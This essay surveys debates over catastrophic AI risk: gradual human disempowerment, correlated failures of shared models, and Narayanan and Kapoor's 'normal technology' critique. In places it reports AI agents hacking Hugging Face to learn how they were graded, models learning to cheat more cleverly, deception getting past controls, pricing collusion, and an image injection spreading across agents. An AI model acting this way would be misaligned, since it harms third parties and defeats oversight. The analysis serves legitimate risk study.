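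Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Defenders can answer that pensioners live among working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. Still, the example shows that a group can keep a government's attention without being economically useful to it.

### Property, votes and the power to refuse

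*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, contains some of the most detailed criticism. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity would lose its economic power. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn something, competition between easily copied systems may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax away more than half of anything left over. People with money would also decide which cultural products succeeded. The notes include a guess that every human losing power, even though AI does what people want, is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

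These are good objections to the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but they offer much less reassurance to people who own no shares. Even according to the notes, only a small fraction of people would own the capital. A permanent worldwide dictatorship by the owners would still count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. The owners may not be safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution rich and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights also last only as long as a state enforces them, so the owners would depend on a state whose loyalty is in doubt.

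Votes are another protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of company for AI agents, points out that people could vote to bar AI from critical sectors, limit the size of AI-run companies with poor records, or redistribute their wealth. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that each time an institution bypasses human judgement, people lose some of the expertise and standing they would need to challenge the next decision, until they can still vote but no longer have power. The British monarchy also kept its authority in name only, but its kings noticed they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. If the comparison holds, people would probably notice their own loss of power, and some of them would fight it.

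Jedlička's main complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Jedlička adds that the professionals whom AI threatens may be better placed to organise than the weavers were. His complaint is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose model allows for temporary recoveries, and the machine-breakers' success was mostly short-lived. Still, the complaint does show that a smooth decline is unlikely. A violent struggle over AI might be no safer than a smooth decline, however, and Jedlička thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause some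 of the worst disruption.

Refusing to use AI is also harder for one person than for a movement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, suggests that workers will compete with colleagues who use AI before they compete with AI alone. A worker who refuses to use it may lose their job to someone who does use it.

### Whether loyal AI would protect people

If AI systems were honest and did what people wanted, they could warn users who were losing influence and help them to organise. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues in particular that, with truthful AI advisers, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies ought to be able to agree not to ruin themselves. It also questions whether handing over decisions to AI is bad, since a well-designed AI might govern better than selfish and ignorant humans.

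A related objection is that the argument depends on AI that is good enough not to seize power but too flawed to stop people from gradually losing it. In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman called such situations unstable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and repair the damage, while people who could no longer repair the damage would lose nearly everything.

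The replies concern whom the AI would be loyal to. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* considers a world where everyone has a personal AI devoted to their interests. This would help a little, but states and corporations would have AI too. A tenant with an excellent AI lawyer may be no better off if the landlord has a hundred of them. A government's AI might also serve the ministry's interests rather than those of voters or even the minister.

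*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that competition isn't necessary. A single AI with the correct goal of promoting human welfare could still find that human overrides get in the way, and could leave people with formal authority but no real control. It is unknown whether an actual system would reason like this. But the argument suggests that a developer could build an AI that serves people's welfare without leaving them in charge, or the reverse.

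### Whether the loss would be permanent

The hardest part of Kulveit and colleagues' case to support is their claim that the loss of influence is "effectively irreversible". People often delegate decisions and take them back when they are unhappy. Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI does not by itself show that either condition is met.

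Competition between countries is the main reason to expect the loss to be permanent. A state that gave up some of AI's benefits to keep its people in charge might fall behind states that didn't, so the most powerful countries could be the ones whose citizens had the least say. Jedlička doubts that all countries would change in the same way. Europe's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy could each lead AI to develop differently than in the United States. If even one large region kept its institutions responsive to people, the loss would not be global, and other regions would have a working example to copy.

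A slow process also leaves time to respond, which the critical notes give as one reason to put off work on the problem. Kulveit and colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. They worry that it would weaken the means of correction, such as elections and an informed public, before most people saw the need for them. History can't settle whether people would respond in time. Dictatorships have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot, but these cases are weak evidence about a state whose soldiers are machines, since no such state has existed.

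Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as the share of major business decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws. These would show how much influence people had handed over, but not whether they could take it back. A government could test that more directly by having its officials try to run an automated service by hand for a month.

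## The case that shared AI systems could fail together

A global disaster could also begin with an ordinary fault, without anyone intending harm. Some researchers worry less about attackers or misaligned AI than about how many institutions rely on the same few models and how quickly problems in one system spread to others. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such risks systemic and note that they "don't require any single AI system to behave badly".

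This view draws on two older ideas. One is that some systems are so complex and fast that minor faults will eventually combine into a disaster. The other comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole crop if every plant is the same variety.

### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called an accident normal if the nature of the system makes it inevitable in the long run, even if it is rare. Ohio University's *Book Review* explains the two features he blamed. A system is interactively complex if separate failures can affect one another in unexpected ways. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part has quick and large effects on others, leaving operators little time to think.

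On 28 March 1979, two cooling pumps at the plant stopped, probably because about a cup of water had leaked from some seals and caused a false signal. Emergency pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Thirteen seconds had passed since the cooling pumps stopped. The operators followed standard procedure and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, which made the overheating worse. Several of the plant's backups had failed at once.

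Heavy use of AI could make other systems more like that plant. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than networks of people, because software is easy to copy, acts quickly and can do many kinds of work. Agents would also worsen a dilemma that Perrow described for managers. Complexity requires operators who can respond to surprises on their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control. A company that lets its agents act freely gives up some of that control, but making them wait for approval loses much of their speed.

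Not every use of AI fits the description. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book for people who work on patient safety, says that many health-care organisations are complex in his sense but that only hospitals are tightly coupled. If a chatbot drafts letters and a clerk reads each one before posting it, a mistake is unlikely to set off anything else. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that anyone applying Perrow's theory to an AI deployment must specify which interactions they mean.

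The claim that accidents are inevitable is also controversial. Perrow (2011) concluded in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist". But air traffic controllers and the crews of aircraft carriers run complex, tightly coupled operations and have a good record of avoiding catastrophe. They train constantly for things going wrong, and few companies train this way for a failure of their AI.

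### One shared cause among a hundred institutions

If institutions share an AI model, a single fault in it may be enough to make several of their systems fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The accident at Three Mile Island, by contrast, required several different faults to coincide.

Take 100 institutions, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the probability that exactly k institutions fail is

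P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k institutions from 100. Adding up the probabilities for every k from 50 to 100 gives about 6 × 10^−72, so at least half of them failing in the same year is practically impossible.

Now suppose that a tenth of each institution's risk comes from a model they all use, while the rest remains independent. A fault in the model has a 0.1% chance each year of making all 100 fail together, so this happens about once in a thousand years. Yet each institution is as safe as before, and the expected number of failures is still one a year, with 0.1 from the shared model and 0.9 from everything else.

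People couldn't easily tell from experience which of these worlds they lived in. Over ten years they would have a 99% chance of never seeing the shared failure, and the scattered incidents would look much the same either way. Inspecting the institutions one at a time wouldn't help much either, because each does have a 1% risk. An inspector would have to know which institutions depend on the same model. Hammond and colleagues mention one way to find out, a public map of which AI products rely on which models and datasets.

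The difference matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures. For example, if one hospital has to turn patients away, ambulances can take them to another, unless every hospital in the region is turning patients away too.

### Same error, same reaction, same provider

Institutions that rely on one model may all make the same error. Suppose five lenders each wrongly reject one sound applicant in ten. If they judge independently, a sound applicant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all five. If all five use the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. Similarly, a popular model could miss a flaw in computer code, or misclassify a new disease as flu in every clinic that uses it.

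Shared AI systems may also react in the same way when no individual decision is wrong. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes herding among AI trading agents in a scenario about an electricity grid. Suppose, for illustration, that a million homes have batteries, each managed by an agent that looks for cheap power. The agents all see the price drop at two in the morning and start charging at 5 kilowatts each. Demand jumps by 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Each agent has done its job, but together they could overload the grid. Separate models might do this too, if they see the same price and have the same goal.

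Something similar contributed to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that, according to later studies, trading algorithms made the crash worse by exploiting temporary market imbalances, but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues add that such algorithms can destabilise a market if they have similar strategies and respond to similar signals. They say the problem could become much more serious if a few frontier models made the decisions for a vast number of apparently different agents.

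Finally, the institutions may all lose access to the model they share if its provider goes bankrupt, loses its data centre or releases an update that cuts off its customers' software. A contract with a second provider may not protect them if both providers use the same data centre, or if the second cannot handle twice its usual number of requests.

These problems need different remedies. Using several models reduces shared errors, but agents that all respond to the same price may need delays or limits on how much they can do at once. To prepare for losing a provider, organizations need spare capacity and staff who can still work without AI.

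### How a better model can make decisions worse

The comparison with farming suggests that a shared model improves decisions in normal times but occasionally fails everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared model can lower the overall quality of decisions even in normal times. In the paper's theoretical model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or buy an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for every customer.

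In an example with invented numbers, there are three applicants, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. Each firm's staff rank the outstanding applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and last 15%. The algorithm ranks that person first 80% of the time, second 10% and last 10%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
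|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 47% | 43% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 53% | 45% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45% chance of hiring the outstanding applicant, instead of the 47% it would have had if both had relied on their staff. The chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 93% to 90%, because the algorithm repeats its mistakes at both firms, while each firm's staff would have judged the applicant separately.

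Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that has this effect. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either must on average be better than the second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must be better off if its rival chose with a less accurate ranking. They compare the result to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

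The theorem does not imply that every better algorithm does harm. If the algorithm in the example ranked the outstanding applicant first 90% of the time, and second or last 5% of the time each, one of the firms would hire that person 95% of the time, which is better than their staff could do. Any loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a hiring market can lose when employers act selfishly on shared advice, and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. Slightly worse hiring is also far from a global catastrophe, which would require a shared model to fail badly at something people cannot easily do without.

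### How failures spread

A failure can also reach institutions that never had the original fault. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. One failure leads to R more, which lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The total is 2 at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. When R is near 1, a slight increase in how strongly institutions depend on one another can therefore double the damage. If R is above 1, a cascade may continue until no institutions are left that could fail. Epidemiologists use the same kind of number to describe how disease spreads, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers borrow methods from public health, among other fields.

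Shared faults and cascades make each other worse. If a fault brings down 100 institutions at once and each failure directly causes an average of 0.9 more (R = 0.9), the expected total is 1,000 failures, provided there are enough institutions that the cascades don't overlap. Monoculture can also increase R, because whatever brings down one copy of a model is likely to bring down others. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment with up to a million AI agents in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. For instance, if the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, it would go from one to a million in about 20 steps.

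Errors can also spread without an attacker. Hammond's group had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each round how many factual questions the model could still answer correctly from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is an older model, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the final article could become unreliable without any single rewrite being very bad.

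The formula treats R as fixed, but it usually varies. Operators can disconnect a failing system, and a bank is more exposed when its partners are already short of money. Darius and colleagues add that the way a collapse spreads through finance probably has no equivalent in other fields. An estimate of R for banks may therefore be of little use for hospitals, and an estimate for the whole economy would be even harder to defend.

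### Many agents with different goals

Agents that act for different owners can also do harm without sharing a flaw. Hammond and colleagues sort these failures by the agents' goals and how people intend them to behave. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as pricing algorithms at German petrol stations seem to have done.

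Hammond's group also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely.

| Risk factor | Meaning | Example from Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A trading agent learned to mislead others about market conditions |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their links alter the whole network | Articles lost accuracy with repeated rewriting |
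| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour certain behaviour | Some models stayed cooperative over many rounds of a game, while others didn't |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that respond to one another create feedback loops | The 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or cannot back down from threats | Automated military retaliation |
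| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Two models together wrote vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, against under 3% for either alone |
| Multi-agent security | Interaction creates new ways to attack | A doctored image spread from agent to agent |

Making each agent loyal to its owner would not solve these problems, because loyal agents can still come into conflict when their owners disagree. Their interactions can also go wrong when the owners have no dispute. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept raising their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed for about $24 million. A similar loop in the market for electricity or grain would be more serious, because people have to buy those goods.

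The taxonomy also complicates the case against monoculture, because differences between agents can cause failures too. Hammond's group trained one model on American driving rules, which have drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on rules for India, which have them pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies of the original model failed in only 2. Similarly, in one of the patterns Darius and colleagues describe for their electricity grid, trading between different kinds of AI agents makes the market chaotic. Variety helps most when institutions work separately and can cover for one another, but institutions that have to act together also need common rules.

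Neither work estimates how likely a global catastrophe is. Hammond and colleagues say that most of the risks they describe have not yet emerged. Darius and colleagues use scenarios to identify possible dangers, including a blackout that brings society to a halt, but scenarios cannot show how often such events would happen.

### Patches, local data and checks

The developer of a shared model can fix a fault for everyone at once, whereas a hundred institutions with separate systems would each have to find and repair their own faults, and some never would. Suppose that a well-maintained shared model cut each institution's annual risk of failure from an independent 1% to 0.2%, all of it from a shared cause. The expected number of failures would fall from one a year to 0.2, but all 100 institutions would fail together once in 500 years on average. The shared model would then be the better choice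 unless losing all 100 at once was more than 500 times as bad as losing one, which is almost certainly not the case for marketing departments but might be for hospitals or power companies.

How much a patch helps depends on how fast the harm happens. A fix after a week prevents most of the damage from a model that gives slightly wrong medical advice, but it would have been useless in the flash crash. A patch can also cause a shared failure, since a bad update reaches everyone as quickly as a good one. Hammond and colleagues recommend releasing updates gradually, so that a fault shows up among a few customers before it reaches the rest. But when the update closes a security hole, a gradual release leaves the other customers exposed for longer. And a developer can't force a patch on people who run their own copies of an open-weight model.

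Whether a failure counts as a catastrophe also depends on how quickly systems recover. The paper loss in the flash crash was ten times the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold, but most of it was reversed the same day. A shared failure would probably kill people on a large scale only if it interrupted power, water, food or medical care for longer than stored supplies and emergency services could cover.

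The other common objection is that institutions that share a model use it differently. A bank adds its own customer records, writes its own instructions and has staff who review the results. These differences could greatly reduce the danger. If each of the 100 institutions had a 90% chance of catching the shared fault, independently of the others, the fault would bring down about ten of them, and the chance that it would bring down half would be negligible.

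That calculation depends on the checks being independent. Two banks that check a model's work with another copy of the same model are likely to miss the same errors, and so are reviewers who have all learned to trust it. Adding customer records may give the model more information about those customers without removing a flaw in its reasoning. Researchers can measure how often different AI systems make the same mistakes. Local checks also do little to prevent herding, because a reviewer looking at any one of the million batteries would see an agent sensibly buying cheap electricity.

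## The case that the catastrophic risks are overstated

The three cases so far largely assume that people will give AI important work, or the means to do serious harm, before they have learned to supervise it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is unlikely. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. Other critics object that talk of catastrophe draws attention and regulation away from the harm AI already causes, and that this suits AI companies.

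Neither group thinks AI is harmless. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan told Mounk that existential threats were a valid worry and that he was glad people were researching them. But he expects AI's large effects, good and bad, to take decades, which would give people time to shape them.

### How fast AI reaches important work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress in AI into methods, products and adoption. Researchers can improve a method, such as a way of training models, very quickly, but companies then have to build products that work outside the laboratory, and customers have to change their habits, staffing and rules. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of learning took place on real roads, where mistakes could kill people.

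Adoption is often slower still. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came after factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers. Generative AI may be similar. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

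They predict that no single advance will automate a large part of the economy at once. If they are right, the danger of a shared failure will grow slowly enough for people to find many of the faults first. The prediction is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, because the gradual disempowerment they describe could also take decades. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the economic part of the argument in May 2026, when US growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he was much less reassured about the risks (Thompson, 2026).

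In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, disputes the claim of slow adoption. Unlike electricity, a chatbot can be used without rebuilding a factory, and people already ask chatbots about their symptoms whether or not a hospital has approved it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having a tool available is different from using it for serious work, and that learning to use it well takes time. That is more true of a company using AI for payroll than of a parent asking a chatbot about a sick child.

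They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine prediction in decisions about people, such as insurance and child protection, and found that most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that testers miss. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly identifying cases that doctors had already diagnosed. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. Such failures give hospitals a reason to adopt these tools slowly, although some adopted this one without waiting.

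Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), their reply to Thompson, that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their case against fearing AI-enabled attacks therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as it helps attackers.

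Another gap in the original essay was that it placed AI's risks mainly in deployment. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. No customer was using these agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test their models.

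### Control without perfect goals

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. The usual argument for a loss of control assumes that a sufficiently capable system will gain power, so safety depends on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead rely on methods that engineers already use to limit what a system can do. For example, a shop that lets an AI agent issue refunds could give it access to orders but not to bank accounts, cap each refund at £50, hold payments for a day so that staff can reverse them, and cut the agent off if it issues more than 100 refunds in an hour. These limits could keep the damage small even if the agent had terrible goals.

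In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against having a person approve every action an AI takes, since that person soon starts approving actions without checking them. They would use audits, automatic monitoring and simpler AI systems that check more capable ones, with people stepping in when something looks wrong. They expect companies to do most of this for commercial reasons, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They also predict that supervising AI will make up a growing share of human work.

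Self-driving cars support the commercial argument. Waymo had a reputation for caution and came to lead the industry, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. A business has less incentive to prevent accidents when someone else bears the harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor want regulation to provide that incentive. Their analysis excludes military AI, one of the areas where Hendrycks and colleagues thought competition was most dangerous.

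In a famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at small jobs first. Told to get paperclips as quickly as possible, it might steal them or break traffic laws, and its owner would shut it down long before giving it control of a factory.

A system that behaved well until it had enough power would get past this defence. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that researchers can look for it by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) discusses a more general form of the argument, that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe. Such a chance helps only if people recognise it, can still act, and are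 willing to accept the losses that acting would cause. The paperclip example easily meets all three conditions, because theft is obvious and the robot is cheap to replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. AI Futures Project objects to putting such risks in a separate category and then giving them less priority. The example tends to support this objection, since astronomers tracked the asteroid closely because they did not yet know whether it would hit. They also knew the date of the possible impact seven years ahead, and nobody has a comparable date for an AI catastrophe.

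### What the Hugging Face incident did to the argument

Many cybersecurity specialists blamed the hack on poor security at OpenAI. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) likewise attributed the year's incidents in general to flaws in oversight and engineering that companies could reduce with known methods. It noted that AI-assisted hackers had mostly used traditional techniques faster or more skilfully, and concluded that the incidents warranted prudence more than panic.

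Narayanan and Kapoor agree that known methods of control would have prevented the hack. This supports their claim that ordinary means can work, but the hack counts against their expectation that companies would use them, and they now say they were "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". The damage also fell on another company, and by their own account of safety, market pressure is weak in such cases. They now want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also say that old security techniques are not enough, and that people will be able to control more capable agents only with adequate investment in new methods.

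Some people who consider the catastrophic risks overstated think one of their main predictions, that dangerous behaviour would appear gradually, has held up. In the known incidents, AI agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces, and the public reaction was fierce. But people can learn only from the incidents they discover. If some agents had hidden their traces well, their incidents would be missing from the record, and agents would still look clumsy from the known cases.

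Paul Christiano, whose early account of a gradual loss of control is discussed above, draws nearly the opposite conclusion in his lectures, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that they mainly lacked the ambition to take over and a view of humans as obstacles. He also says that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If this is common, models as well as their developers may learn from small incidents.

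The two sides also disagree about how long today's conditions will last. The 2025 essay claimed that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He was not very worried about self-improving AI, the usual candidate for such a discontinuity. Christiano expects AI to begin speeding up AI research within the next year or two.

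### Predictions about what AI can do

The case for ordinary control rests partly on the claim that AI will not greatly outperform people who have AI tools of their own. To make this claim testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuasion matters for control because a supervisor whom the system could talk into anything would be a poor safeguard.

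*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published a year later, disputes both predictions, and newer evidence counts against the one about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction may still hold as worded, because giving to charity is not clearly against a person's interests, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had made about an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus. But their broader idea, that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve, looks much weaker.

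They have also revised their view of hacking. The original essay held that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems and fix the flaws first. They now find it plausible that AI will favour attackers, and say they underestimated how fast AI's abilities could improve in a single field.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on limiting the damage from powerful AI, because they doubt that anyone can keep it out of the wrong hands for long. They call attempts to restrict access, such as licensing developers and banning open-weight models, nonproliferation, by analogy with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls could work at least partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent and that open-weight models are only months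 behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies supplying everyone else, which would make the monoculture problem worse.

Resilience means strengthening whatever an attacker would have to get past or damage. For a biological attack, this could mean better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. For computers, it could mean paying people who report flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power grids test their defences. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programs have long found software flaws faster than any person could, and that these tools were free to download. Defenders used them too, so they became part of normal defence. By contrast, the US government tried to restrict encryption software but backed down, and encryption later made online banking possible.

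The comparison depends on how quickly defenders can repair what AI finds. According to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026), Microsoft's security release for November 2026 addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier. If assessing each one took half an hour, the work would have grown from about 32 hours to more than 600, or nearly four months of full-time work for one person. With so many fixes to test, it becomes harder to choose between a hurried update and a late one. Better detection eventually helps defenders, but only if they can afford enough staff to handle the fixes.

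A delay of a few months is more valuable than it sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they consider this a fairly mild measure. They object more strongly to what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harm that nobody has demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

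Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience has a political weakness. The executive can restrict a handful of companies with one decision, but protecting thousands of hospitals and local agencies takes money, legislation and years of cooperation. They call the US government's record on this underwhelming. Some resilience measures could also backfire if the sceptics are wrong. Wide access to open-weight models helps defenders and reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but nobody can withdraw a released model if it turns out to be uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

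### Whether catastrophe talk crowds out present harms

The other main criticism predates the incidents of 2026 and does not depend on how fast people adopt AI. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential paper on the dangers of language models, replied in a public statement. They said the letter drew attention to imagined risks and away from worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that these harms come from what people and companies choose to do, so regulation should make companies open about their systems and accountable for them.

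The strongest version of the argument is that legislatures can pass only so many laws and regulators have only so many inspectors, so work on catastrophic risks leaves less capacity to deal with other harms from AI. California's SB 53, for example, places duties on developers whose models might help to kill 50 people, but none on landlords whose screening software wrongly rejects tenants. Talk of rogue AI can also lead people to blame the software for a harmful decision when a manager chose that software and ignored complaints about it.

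Companies may also benefit from a regulatory pause. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that a pause would help to preserve the leading companies' advantage and let them cut back on expensive research and earn money from less ambitious products as they prepared to sell shares to the public. The commentary still warns against dismissing the safety concerns. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are a reason to look for independent evidence, but they don't show that the danger is small.

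The evidence from 2026 is mixed on the suspicion that AI companies warn of catastrophe to serve their own interests. OpenAI withheld its latest model over safety concerns, which counts against the suspicion because a company earns nothing from a product it doesn't release. But after months of alarm, leading executives met at the White House and voluntarily agreed to new internal controls, outside audits and more oversight by their boards. Critics who expected talk of catastrophe to end in self-regulation could reasonably point to that meeting.

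Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did.

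In *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (2023), Erich Grunewald looked outside the laboratory for signs that attention to extinction risk had reduced attention to present harms. He examined new policies, internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, and fundraising by organisations that work on them. He found some reason to think it had not, though he considered none of the evidence conclusive. Interest in AI was growing quickly at the time, so the campaigners might have gained even more if extinction risk had received less attention.

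Together these studies make it unlikely that warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They are much weaker evidence about legislators, whose time is more limited than the public's capacity for concern. California is again a small counterexample. Its rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect in the same week of 2025 that the governor signed SB 53. One state can't settle the matter, but California shows that a government can act on both kinds of harm at once.

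Present harms and catastrophic risks may also have the same causes. A lender that releases a biased model and a laboratory that lets its agents reach the internet have both used a system without adequate checks, and other people are harmed as a result. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative view, present harms may even be early stages of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to joining the two criticisms, because they think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and the displacement of workers.

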